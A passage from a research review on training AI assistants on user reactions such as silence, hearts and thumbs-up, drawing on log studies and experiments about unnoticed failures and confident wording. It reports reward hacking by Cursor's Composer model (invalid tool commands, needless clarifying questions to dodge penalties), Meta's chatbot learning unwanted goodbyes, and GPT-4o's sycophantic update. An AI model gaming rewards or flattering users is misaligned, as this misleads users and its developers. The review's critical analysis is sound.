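Annotators working from the conversation alone agreed about walkaways in 49% of cases. They became consistent once they worked from the same tags, but that mostly shows that they drew similar conclusions from the same information. The tags themselves are less reliable. When the models tagged conversations separately, their agreement was 0.49 on whether an answer contained a factual error and 0.46 on false confidence.

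Even perfect agreement between the models wouldn't prove the labels right, because the models could make the same mistakes. Nobody asked the WildChat users whether they got what they needed, but human checks of the labels help a little. For the March version, Potts and Sudhof each read 100 conversations and judged the annotations to be of high quality, though they had the model's analysis in front of them, which could have influenced them.

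Confidence traps are easier to identify reliably than walkaways. A confidence trap by definition involves incorrect information, which an annotator can in principle check against the facts, whereas the log of a walkaway can look identical to that of a satisfied user closing the window.

### Chats with only one exchange

About 63% of the conversations consist of one user message and one answer. Failed answers in this group are almost impossible to see, because a user would have had to send a second message to complain.

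About 50% of failures in longer conversations were invisible, compared with 79% across all conversations. If every failure in a single-exchange chat counts as invisible, these percentages imply that such chats account for about 58% of all failures. Much of the gap therefore comes from chats with no later user message in which a reaction could appear.

Leaving these chats out also biases the estimate, because it excludes people who gave up after a bad first answer. A no-follow-up signal wrongly counts their silence as success. The 50% comes only from longer conversations, where users had already shown they were willing to write back.

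### Newer models, with no users

The logs come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old. To see whether the pattern persists in more recent models, Potts and Sudhof had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 answer the prompts from the 2,000 single-exchange chats. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10% for the newer models, and the great majority of the remaining failures were again invisible.

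The fall is good evidence that answers improved, though Opus 4.6 graded some of its own answers and might not recognise errors it would make itself. The finding about visibility is much less useful, because no user saw the new answers or had a chance to react to them. The annotators still classed many of the failures as walkaways.

For the March version, a more capable model reviewed 1,044 failures and judged that 91% involved the way the assistant and user interacted. Potts and Sudhof estimated that 94% of those problems would persist with a better model. The rerun suggests that this was too pessimistic, at least for single exchanges. Sonnet 4.6 still answered without clarifying an unclear request in 21.7% of cases, down from 39.5% in the original chats. It gave users more than they had asked for in 27.9% of cases, up from 17.2%, and that habit could itself reduce follow-ups.

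If fewer than one answer in ten fails, most silent users have an adequate answer, so a label that counts silence as success will usually be right. But the incentive to be accurate can still be weak if users catch few of the errors, as in the four-number model.

### Do skilled users notice more?

Potts and Sudhof's April 2026 follow-up, *A paradox of AI fluency*, examined how users' skill with AI affects what appears in the logs. They sampled about 1,000 English conversations a month from a larger WildChat collection, from May 2023 to July 2025. They used a Claude model to rate each user's skill on four levels, based on habits such as refining a request over several turns or passively accepting whatever the assistant wrote.

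The main analysis leaves out two unusual clusters that would have distorted the results. One came from a chatbot in an online gaming group. The other came from a viral 2023 prompt for writing instructions to the image generator Midjourney, which often produced poor results and accounted for 4,335 of the 26,958 conversations. The larger study drew on logs from the same period, so the prompt may explain some of its high failure rate. In the follow-up's main sample, 33% of conversations failed.

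Skilled users had more failures, with 64% of their conversations containing one, compared with 24% for the least skilled. But 59% of the skilled users' failures were visible, compared with 12% for the least skilled. Converting these shares into conversations gives a clearer picture (figures are rounded):

| Out of 100 conversations | Least skilled | Most skilled |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 76 | 36 |
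| Visible failure | 3 | 38 |
| Mixed | 1 | 12 |
| Invisible failure | 21 | 14 |
| Share of complaint-free conversations that failed | 21% | 28% |

The last row shows that skilled users complain about far more of their failures than less skilled users do, yet when a skilled user doesn't complain, a hidden failure is somewhat more likely. This is probably because skilled users bring harder tasks, with an average difficulty of 3.1 on a five-point scale compared with 1.5. A developer who counted only skilled users' silence as success wouldn't necessarily get more accurate labels.

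Harder tasks seem to cause more errors and also make them less visible. In a statistical model that controlled for conversation length, subject and difficulty, each step up in skill doubled the odds that a failure was visible, while each extra point of difficulty cut those odds by more than a third. Skill also slightly raised the chance of success when difficulty and length were held constant.

Potts and Sudhof plausibly conclude that active engagement makes failures visible, but this conclusion is partly built into their measure of skill. The model rated users' skill from the same conversations, and pushing back on an answer counts both as a sign of skill and as the reaction that makes a failure visible. An expert who silently spotted an error and left would look like a passive novice. Testing users' skill separately, before they chatted, would avoid this problem.

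### Dissatisfied users who do nothing

An annotator reading a log can't easily distinguish a user who missed an error from one who noticed it and gave up. In *Understanding Users’ Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) recruited people online who used ChatGPT for practical purposes and asked them to look through the past month's chats for answers that had disappointed them. Participants explained what was wrong with each answer and what they had done about it. After filtering, the data covered 377 GPT-3.5 answers reported by 94 people.

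In 34% of cases, participants had done nothing to fix the problem and had either moved on to something else or ended the conversation. The figure was 47% when averaged per person, so that those who submitted many answers don't dominate. Both are close to the 40% used in the four-number model for users who notice an error and leave silently.

Silence may hide factual errors less often than other failures. Participants rated inaccuracy the most serious kind of problem, at 6.5 out of 10, and tended to respond by pointing out or correcting the mistake. They were more likely to do nothing after a refusal, or when they couldn't see the reasoning behind an answer. One participant left because "there was no common understanding" and didn't want to explain further. A no-follow-up signal would reward the assistant for that refusal.

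People who rated their knowledge of language models as low did nothing in 39% of cases, compared with 31% for people who rated it as high. A few people with many cases may have produced this gap, because averaging each person's rate gives 44% for the low group and 47% for the high group.

High- and low-knowledge users differed more clearly in what they complained about. On average, 24% of a high-knowledge user's complaints concerned accuracy, compared with 14% for a low-knowledge user. Perhaps knowledgeable users catch more errors, but they may also ask questions that lead to more errors. Kim and colleagues collected only problems that users had noticed, so their data can show how often people give up silently but not how many errors they missed.

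Users may also express frustration just before they go silent. In the Google logs described earlier, unhappy engineers had longer conversations than happy ones, but *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), which examines students' ChatGPT logs, found that messages expressing frustration were among the strongest signs that a student would stop. Thanks often came at the end of a successful exchange, so a developer who looks only at whether a conversation ended would give the frustrated and thankful students the same label. One student in these logs needed information from outside the chat to question an answer, and doubted it because a friend had received a different score.

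People also react differently to errors. In their experiment with correct and fabricated answers, Nahar and colleagues found that the difference in satisfaction between the two depended on participants' need for closure, or how strongly they prefer a definite answer to uncertainty.

### How seldom assistants ask

Some failures begin with a request that the assistant should have clarified. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied how people and assistants establish that they understand each other. They used GPT-4o-mini to label each message in samples from WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat, and checked its labels against 108 messages that three of the researchers labelled by hand.

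AI assistants asked for or offered clarification in 2% of their turns, compared with 6% for their users. A person in the assistant's place might not have done so more often, since people who played the assistant in a third dataset, helping with set tasks, also clarified in only 2% of turns. A bigger difference was that AI assistants gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants.

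Users did much of the work of clearing up misunderstandings, correcting one in 18% of their messages to AI assistants and rephrasing a request in another 5%. The rates were 3% and 4% with human assistants. The tasks also differed, so the type of assistant may not explain the whole gap.

Users were more likely to correct or repeat an earlier request if they had just done so. In WildChat, the chance was 12% at the start of a conversation and 30% after a message that corrected or repeated a request. In Bing Chat, it rose from 8% to 32%. The first misunderstanding may have caused the later ones, or some requests may have been hard throughout. These figures leave out anyone who quit after the first bad answer, since only people who kept writing could correct the assistant again.

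Shaikh and colleagues also found that users sometimes close a chat and retry their request in a new one. Among WildChat users with several conversations, 10.7% of sessions began with the user correcting or rephrasing a request from the previous 30 minutes. A developer who looks at each chat separately would miss these follow-ups and reward the first attempt because it ended in silence.

To test whether assistants can tell when to ask a question, the researchers built a set of 1,740 real opening requests. Some were clear. Others, such as a piece of code with no instruction, were so incomplete that users had probably needed several attempts. Models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded appropriately to 96% of the clear requests, which they only had to answer, but to only 2% of those that called for a question. Newer models seem to do better, judging by Sonnet 4.6's results in the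 rerun, but training on silence would work against that improvement.

### What the logs imply for the detection rate

None of these studies directly measured how often users notice failures, but combining them gives a rough range. Users reacted to at least part of 21% of the failures in the larger Potts and Sudhof study. If they left 34% to 47% of the problems they noticed unmentioned, as Kim and colleagues' participants did, they noticed about 32% to 40% of failures. The same calculation gives 76% to 94% for longer conversations, where users reacted to about half of the failures.

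The range is wide because each estimate starts from a biased sample. The lower estimate includes users who left but may have been satisfied with a good answer, while the higher one includes only users who wrote back at least once. Both estimates count whole conversations, so a conversation with both noticed and unnoticed errors counts as noticed, even if the user missed the most serious one. If the AI annotators missed some of the same errors as users, both estimates would be too low.

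How often silence hides a failed answer almost certainly varies by subject. In *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, software development had the strongest association with visible failures among the ten most common subjects. Potts and Sudhof suggest that programmers can check the output and are inclined to object when it is wrong. Silence is therefore a better sign that an answer worked in coding than in other subjects, but it is still imperfect because code can run without errors and compute the wrong thing.

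Confidence traps were more closely associated with subjects that depend on factual knowledge, where a user often asks because she can't judge the answer. Developers can probably learn the least from silence in those subjects. Silent mismatches were more typical in creative writing, where the user can see that a story isn't what she wanted but may not bother to say so. These differences were weaker when the researchers compared simple proportions, so they support treating subjects differently but don't show how large the correction should be.

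## Do confident answers stop people from checking, even when they are wrong?

Chat logs record what users did after an answer, but not what they would have done if the assistant had worded it differently. Experiments can test this by showing different people the same answer with different wording. Confident wording could stop people from noticing errors. Stated doubt could lead them to check a wrong answer, which helps them, or a right one, which takes time and may even lead them to reject it. A no-follow-up signal penalizes the assistant for both kinds of check.

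### Who still has a question?

The closest test of a no-follow-up signal is in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 308 US adults eight yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a prepared answer from a fictional assistant called Theta, and half of the answers were wrong. Answers included an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither. The researchers generated the text with GPT-4o and took the sources from the AI search engine Perplexity.

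Participants gave their own answer, then either wrote a follow-up question or said they were satisfied and wouldn't ask one. The table shows how often they asked no follow-up question and how often they accepted a wrong answer.

| What Theta gave | No follow-up, right answer | No follow-up, wrong answer | Accepted wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.6% | 34.7% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 71.8% | 72.4% | 82.8% |
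| Sources | 65.6% | 52.9% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 87.3% | 74.4% | 76.9% |

Adding an explanation cut follow-up questions by more than half for both right and wrong answers. Under the "silence is good" rule, a wrong answer with an explanation would receive a reward of 0.72, the same as a right answer with an explanation. A right answer without an explanation would receive only two-fifths as much.

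When Theta gave sources, participants asked about wrong answers roughly 13 percentage points more often than about right ones, with or without an explanation. A lack of follow-up questions was therefore a sign of accuracy only when participants had a way to check. Even so, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source ended up with the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Participants chose whether to open sources, so those who did may have been more careful and would have done better anyway.

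Three of the twelve wrong explanations also contradicted themselves. In the Brazil example, Theta answered yes, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which is about half. Participants accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contained a contradiction like this, but they still accepted 70% of them, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent.

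The experiment probably understates how often people notice errors in everyday use. The researchers picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, so the wrong answer often matched what participants would have guessed. Theta also never replied to follow-up questions, so the exact rates are a poor guide to real chats. The comparison between formats is more trustworthy because each participant saw every format.

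### Longer and surer answers

An explanation could lead people to ask fewer questions because it contains useful evidence or because it makes the answer look finished. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these two effects in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Their 301 participants read exam-style or trivia questions answered by GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

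To test how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones, the researchers measured how often participants gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would produce 50%. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants managed about 59% or 60%. The probabilities that the models computed internally managed 75% to 78%, so they were a much better guide to the models' errors than the estimates users formed from the text.

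In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the answers. For GPT-3.5, long explanations were about 115 words and short ones 34, while a third version gave no reasons. Participants trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than none. But longer explanations didn't help them spot errors. They told right answers from wrong ones 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

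Stated certainty has a strong effect too. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that opened with particular phrases. The rate was 96% for "I am certain it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's". The paper reports these rates in steps of 4 percentage points, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates is far too large for the small sample to explain.

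People's confidence in their own answers also rises more than their accuracy when they see a model's answer. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), one group answered questions alone, then saw a model's answer along with its stated confidence. Their accuracy rose from 62% to 70%, but their average confidence rose from 69% to 85%, so their overconfidence grew from 7 to 15 percentage points.

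### AI search against ordinary search

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, let people decide how much to check. They asked 90 US participants to choose between two cars in each of five tasks. The better car had more cargo space relative to its length. Some participants used a search tool built on GPT-3.5, which answered in sentences, and the others used an ordinary search engine that returned links. For the last task, the researchers picked a car whose cargo space GPT-3.5 tended to get wrong because it confused the seats-up and seats-down figures.

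| | AI search | Ordinary search |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Queries per task | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Rating of the experience (out of 5) | 4.41 | 3.10 |
| Correct choice, first four tasks | 95% | 92% |
| Correct choice, task where the AI tended to err | 47% | 93% |

A developer who saw only the first three rows would conclude that the AI tool was better. That would be fair for the first four tasks, where people using it got equally good results in half the time. On the last task, 27 of the 51 people using the AI tool received a wrong answer. None of them queried that answer again, and all 27 chose the wrong car. The other 24 didn't catch the error either; they got correct figures because of how they happened to word their queries.

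So nobody detected this error within the tool, and the two groups rated their results about equally reliable. GPT-3.5 is old, and a current model would be less likely to confuse the two figures. But the wrong answer would not have looked suspicious to anyone who didn't already know the car, and that problem doesn't depend on the model's age.

In a smaller experiment reported by The Decoder, people fact-checking a news story scored 5.83 on average with ChatGPT and 8.37 with Google search. The researchers judged that 70.8% of the ChatGPT group relied on it too much, but the sample was too small to be representative.

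### Useful checks and needless ones

Spatharioti and colleagues then tested whether a warning would make people check. In a second experiment with 120 participants, the tool ran on GPT-3, so the researchers could read the probability the model assigned to each number. For some participants, the tool highlighted in red any number with a probability of 50% or less. On the task where the tool tended to err, 26% of people without highlighting chose the right car. With highlighting, 53% to 58% did, depending on whether the tool also marked the more probable numbers in green.

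The researchers counted further queries among people who had begun by asking for the full comparison:

| | Queried again after a right answer | Queried again after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No highlighting | 2 of 19 (11%) | 2 of 19 (11%) |
| Highlighting | 5 of 24 (21%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |

Highlighting raised the rate of needless checks by about 10 percentage points and the rate of useful checks by about 38. The groups are small, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the highlighting clearly did more than make people warier in general.

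If a developer rewarded the absence of another query, right and wrong answers would both get a reward of 0.89 without highlighting. With highlighting, right answers would get 0.79 and wrong ones 0.52, so the absence of another query would become a reasonable guide to accuracy. But highlighting would also lower the average reward, from 0.89 to 0.76 for a tool that is right 90% of the time. A developer maximising the average reward would therefore remove highlighting, even though it had doubled users' accuracy on the hard task.

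These warnings worked partly because GPT-3 tended to assign low probabilities to wrong numbers. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges that were unrelated to whether the answer was correct. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web as they liked. One group worked without AI. The others saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of them wrong. For two of those groups, the researchers added a hedge to a random half of the answers. One of the two saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

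When plain AI answers were wrong, people who saw them got only 33% of those questions right, compared with 65% for people who had no AI. They probably did worse because they stopped looking for the answer themselves. Only 19% said they had based an answer on their own web search, compared with 93% of the group without AI.

First-person hedges raised overall accuracy from 64% to 73%. Impersonal hedges raised it to 68%, which was not a significant improvement. Even with first-person hedges, people did no better than those who worked without AI (74%), though an assistant that was right more than half the time would presumably have changed that.

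Within each hedged group, the researchers could also compare answers that had a hedge with answers that didn't:

| | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

Each entry is the share of questions that participants answered correctly. A first-person hedge raised this share by about 8 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3 when the AI was right. An impersonal hedge raised it by 15 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 12 when the AI was right.

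Random hedging therefore helps only if the assistant is wrong often enough. On these figures, first-person hedges stop helping once the assistant is right more than about 74% of the time, and impersonal hedges stop helping above about 57%. These thresholds are rough because the estimates have wide margins of error. Still, an assistant that is usually right and adds the same caveat to everything would probably make its users slightly less accurate. This is the best argument for a reward that discourages hedging, but it applies only to hedges that don't reflect how likely the assistant is to be wrong.

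From their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the AI's stated certainty matched its internal probability. In these cases, participants' estimates separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones better than they had with ordinary explanations. Participants' own answers didn't improve, though. Most lacked specialist knowledge, and knowing that an answer is doubtful is of limited use to people who can't find a better one. When they overruled the AI, they were right 33% of the time, on questions where the AI had been right 39% of the time.

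### Checks that leave no trace in the chat

In the medical experiment, people checked hedged answers mainly by going elsewhere. In the first-person group, they did their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. An assistant's log would show no follow-up for any of those searches, so a no-follow-up rule would not penalize a hedge that led to one. The four-number model, in which a hedge brings users back with more questions, may therefore be too pessimistic for products whose users can easily open a search engine.

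Rewarding retention might penalize first-person hedges. Kim and colleagues asked participants whether they would want to use the system. The group that saw first-person hedges had improved the most in accuracy, but it scored 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for the group that saw no hedges.

Users also sometimes write back without checking anything. Before the experiment with Theta, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people solve three tasks each with ChatGPT, then repeat the tasks with suggested follow-ups such as "Explain step by step" and "I think you are wrong. Try again". Across 47 repeated tasks, participants changed their answer only 3 times. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. One reason they gave for feeling surer was that ChatGPT had given the same answer several times, which is weak evidence because a model can repeat a mistake. Checking sources worked better, and was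 involved in 7 of the 11 cases in which a participant overcame a wrong answer from ChatGPT.

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) found a similar split between writing more and checking more. It covers 9,830 conversations with Claude, each with several exchanges, from one week in January 2026. In about 12% of them, Claude produced an "artifact" such as a document, code or an interactive tool. A Claude model labelled what users did in each conversation.

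| User behaviour | Difference when Claude produced an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarified their goal | +14.7 points |
| Refined the work over several turns | +9.7 points |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 points |
| Checked facts | −3.7 points |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 points |

People gave more instructions and raised fewer challenges. Anthropic suggests that a polished result may look as though it needs no questioning, which would fit the findings on longer explanations. It also suggests that accuracy may matter less when someone is designing a web page, and that users may test code outside the chat. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, because people chose their own tasks and nobody measured whether the artifacts were correct. At most, it shows that a follow-up message is a poor sign of scrutiny, since a user can ask for a larger font on a chart without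 checking whether its numbers are right.

### When the assistant asks first

A confident tone can put people at ease, and *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that an assistant's clarifying questions can too. In the study, 180 participants each made three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone then read a recommendation that a language model had written in advance, and decided whether to use it unchanged or ask for changes. Two of every three recommendations broke one of the stated requirements, for example by proposing a lock with a two-week wait.

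| | No questions first | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Part of this increase was justified, because people who had answered questions got recommendations that followed the preferences they had just expressed, while the other group got options picked at random. But they also seem to have looked less carefully at the topics they had discussed. When the fault lay in a part of the decision that a question had covered, they accepted the recommendation 60% of the time and named the fault 23% of the time. When it lay elsewhere, the figures were 43% and 37%. A better match with their preferences can't easily explain why they named the fault less often when a question had covered it.

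If a developer rewards a clarifying question when the user doesn't reply to the final answer, the question would therefore receive almost as much reward when that answer is faulty as when it is correct.

The experiment also gives rare direct estimates of two quantities in the four-number model. After the researchers explained each fault, participants said they had noticed it in 50% of cases without the questions and 40% with them, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. When they had noticed, they still left the faulty part unchanged 24% of the time, compared with the worked example's 40% for users who see an error and leave silently. The noticing rates are probably too high for ordinary use, because people tend to overestimate in hindsight what they noticed and the requirements stayed on the screen the whole time.

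Factual errors were much harder to spot. In a pilot study, Zheng and colleagues showed 21 people one recommendation that broke a requirement and one that contradicted its own source. Six noticed the broken requirement and one noticed the factual error. The researchers dropped factual errors from the main experiment because so few people would have caught them. With only 21 people, the rates are very uncertain, but like the car searches, they suggest that people can check an answer against what they asked for but rarely check it against the facts.

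### When fewer questions mean a better answer

Some of these results favour the view that people stop asking because they have what they need. Theta's explanations raised users' accuracy from 67% to 78% when Theta was right, and lowered it by less, from 22% to 17%, when Theta was wrong. An assistant that is usually right therefore helps people by explaining itself, even if its explanations make them less critical.

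Suppose Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted to each type of answer as they did in the experiment. The four formats would then have produced these results:

| What Theta gave | Participants' accuracy | No follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 63% | 29% |
| Sources | 69% | 64% |
| Explanation | 72% | 72% |
| Explanation and sources | 74% | 86% |

The two columns rank the formats in the same order. A developer who rewarded a lack of follow-up would have ended up with explanations and sources, the format that left people best informed. At Theta's real accuracy of 50%, sources alone would have narrowly ranked first for accuracy, but few developers would release an assistant that inaccurate.

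The agreement depends on the sources being real. The sources in the experiment were relevant and mostly accurate because the researchers had reviewed them. In training, an assistant would receive the same reward for any list of links that kept users from following up, and participants opened none of the sources for 74% of the answers that had them. Kim and colleagues warn that poor or invented sources could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy. They didn't test this, but a reward based on silence would do little to discourage such sources.

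## What happened when deployed assistants were trained on user reactions?

In the experiments on confident wording, the researchers prepared the answers themselves. When a company trains an assistant on users' reactions, the assistant's wording shifts towards whatever users react to. Meta's training on heart emojis is a useful first case because Han and colleagues published its side effects as well as its gains.

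People often end a chat by reacting to the last message with a heart instead of replying, so a heart is related to silence, though the two are different signals.

### How hearts taught a chatbot to say goodbye

A random million messages would contain only about 1,000 hearts, so the researchers built a set of a million examples in which 100,000 had hearts. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, and the chatbot's reply, with a label of 1 for a heart and 0 for none. A good answer to someone who never uses hearts therefore got the same 0 as a bad answer.

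The reward model trained on this set predicted hearts well. It scored a message with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users.

Han and colleagues combined this reward model with two others they had trained on annotators' judgements of helpfulness and safety. They kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and trained three versions of the chatbot, with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for hearts. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

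| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is about 280 extra hearts per million messages. Helpfulness scores fell by 4–5% at the lower weight and by 16% at the higher one, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the scale has no natural zero. On the usual reading of such scores, a gap of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the original chatbot's answer about 56% of the time, a noticeable but moderate loss.

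The goodbyes came from a pattern in the logs, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as an average message to get a heart. A user says good night, the chatbot says goodbye, and the user adds a heart before leaving. The reward model learned that farewells tend to get hearts, and training then made farewells more common, including in conversations the user didn't want to end. In one example, the chatbot replied to a greeting with "It was nice chatting with you". In another, the version with the highest weight on hearts responded to a user's gibberish by repeatedly saying goodbye.

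Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many closing questions, such as "How can I help you further?" When a user mentioned having a bad day, the original chatbot ended its reply by asking what was on the user's mind, while the higher-scoring reply ended by offering resources.

The goodbyes probably produced few of the extra hearts. Even if the word "bye" doubled a message's chance of getting a heart, using it in two more messages per hundred would raise the total number of hearts by only about 2%. More of the rise probably came from the chatbot's tone, which became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

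This is good evidence that training on reactions can teach an assistant to end conversations. It is weaker evidence for confident closure, because a chatbot can say goodbye without sounding surer of its facts. Han and colleagues didn't report whether the chatbot's factual accuracy changed. They found that the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, although users often gave hearts to answers they believed were correct. They concluded that the reward model was probably useful only for tone and style.

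The reward model also tended to give lower scores to justified refusals, because users rarely leave a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Removing such examples from the training data made little difference, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the problem.

### A coding model that asked too many questions

Programmers' behaviour should be a better guide to accuracy, because they can often run the code. Jackson and colleagues tested training on user reactions with Cursor's coding model, Composer 1.5, by comparing versions among real users. The model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often.

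Better code would produce both changes, but so would errors that are harder to notice, because a programmer who misses a bug keeps the edit and doesn't complain. Response times also fell by 10.3%, which alone could have made users happier. Cursor runs each new version through coding tests before releasing it. These tests should catch a large drop in ability but might miss a small shift from obvious bugs to subtle ones.

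Composer also found two ways to avoid bad rewards. One was issuing invalid tool commands, as described earlier, and the other was asking clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it learned to ask a question instead of making an edit that looked risky. The team wanted it to ask about ambiguous requests, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking in other cases. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until the team noticed and changed the reward.

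Training on users' behaviour doesn't always favour closure. A no-follow-up rule would discourage clarifying questions, but Composer learned to ask too many because its developers scored edits and left questions mostly unscored, so it could avoid a penalty by asking instead of editing.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with, because real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving than a simulated test. Each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". That is fair for hacks that annoy users or show up in the product's statistics, as both of these did, but it doesn't help with errors that nobody notices.

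Cursor had already used live training on a simpler product. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trains its autocomplete system on whether programmers accept or reject its suggestions. The system handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor reported that the new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

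If the 28% increase in acceptance rate is relative, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%, since the system showed 21% fewer suggestions and 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. Nearly all of the improvement came from training the system to leave out suggestions that programmers would have rejected. Programmers' reactions are clearer than chat users' because a programmer can judge a short suggestion at a glance and rejecting it leaves a record, while a chat user who doubts an answer can close the window without recording that doubt.

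### Using "user continues" without training on it directly

Meta took a more cautious approach with its social chatbots, which play characters that users create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes fifteen versions of the underlying model. Meta was aiming for engagement, so it treated an ended conversation as a bad sign. It used one model to predict whether a user would write again within ten minutes of a reply, and another to predict whether the user would give the reply a thumbs-up.

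The main reward came from annotators who compared pairs of replies. The researchers used these predictions about users as extra scores when selecting training examples, not as rewards in reinforcement learning. For each message from a real conversation, a model wrote several replies, and the highest-scoring one entered the training set if it passed a threshold.

Nie and colleagues had found several problems with using the user signals directly:

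- Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and waited for the concrete answer that followed. A model trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore preferred wordy answers to questions.
- Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks, flattery and good wishes are common. The reward model then favoured that kind of language.
- Some activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation, had very different proportions of positive and negative labels. The reward model could use the activity as a shortcut without judging the reply.
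- The reward model put too much weight on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

The first problem resembles what the four-number model predicts for clarifying questions, although the signal here was a thumbs-up. The second also occurred with hearts, a different reaction in a different product. Together they suggest that the timing of a reaction matters as much as its meaning, because people tend to react when they are about to leave.

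A reward model trained on user conversations scored version 12's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, a much higher rate than usual. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The researchers concluded that they had optimised too hard against the first reward model, so they now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat 65% as the limit.

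Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement. The best results were an 8.8% rise in how widely users engaged over the week and a 19.4% rise in how much each active user engaged. These figures don't isolate the effect of predicting whether users would continue, because the researchers changed many things at once, including adding image generation. The tests also lasted only seven days, which would have been too short to detect the drop in activity in the search-engine experiment described earlier.

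The accuracy figures are also weak evidence about the effects of training on public reactions. Version 7 scored below the general-purpose model it came from on a broad knowledge test (79.5% compared with 83.6%) and on hard mathematics problems (50.5% compared with 68.0%), but it was the last version before the public launch, so it predates the use of those reactions. The researchers were building characters for entertainment and accepted some loss of general ability.

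Han and colleagues at Meta had shown that reinforcement learning on user signals could increase the number of heart reactions. In March 2026, Nie and colleagues, also at Meta, still described how to use these signals effectively as an open research question. Both teams found similar biases, so their disagreement is partly about how much bias a developer is willing to tolerate as a side effect.

### The ChatGPT update that users preferred

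OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also reinforced users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published more detail on 2 May 2025 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, but that a thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong.

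This was an early assessment of several changes made together, so the ratings may not have caused all of the flattery. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats made it worse in some cases.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a fuller account of the decision to release the update in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article for which they interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The company had tested several candidate versions on samples of users. According to four employees, users preferred one version's answers and were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day when using it. A team that tests ChatGPT's manner by hand thought this version felt wrong and was "too eager to keep the conversation going".

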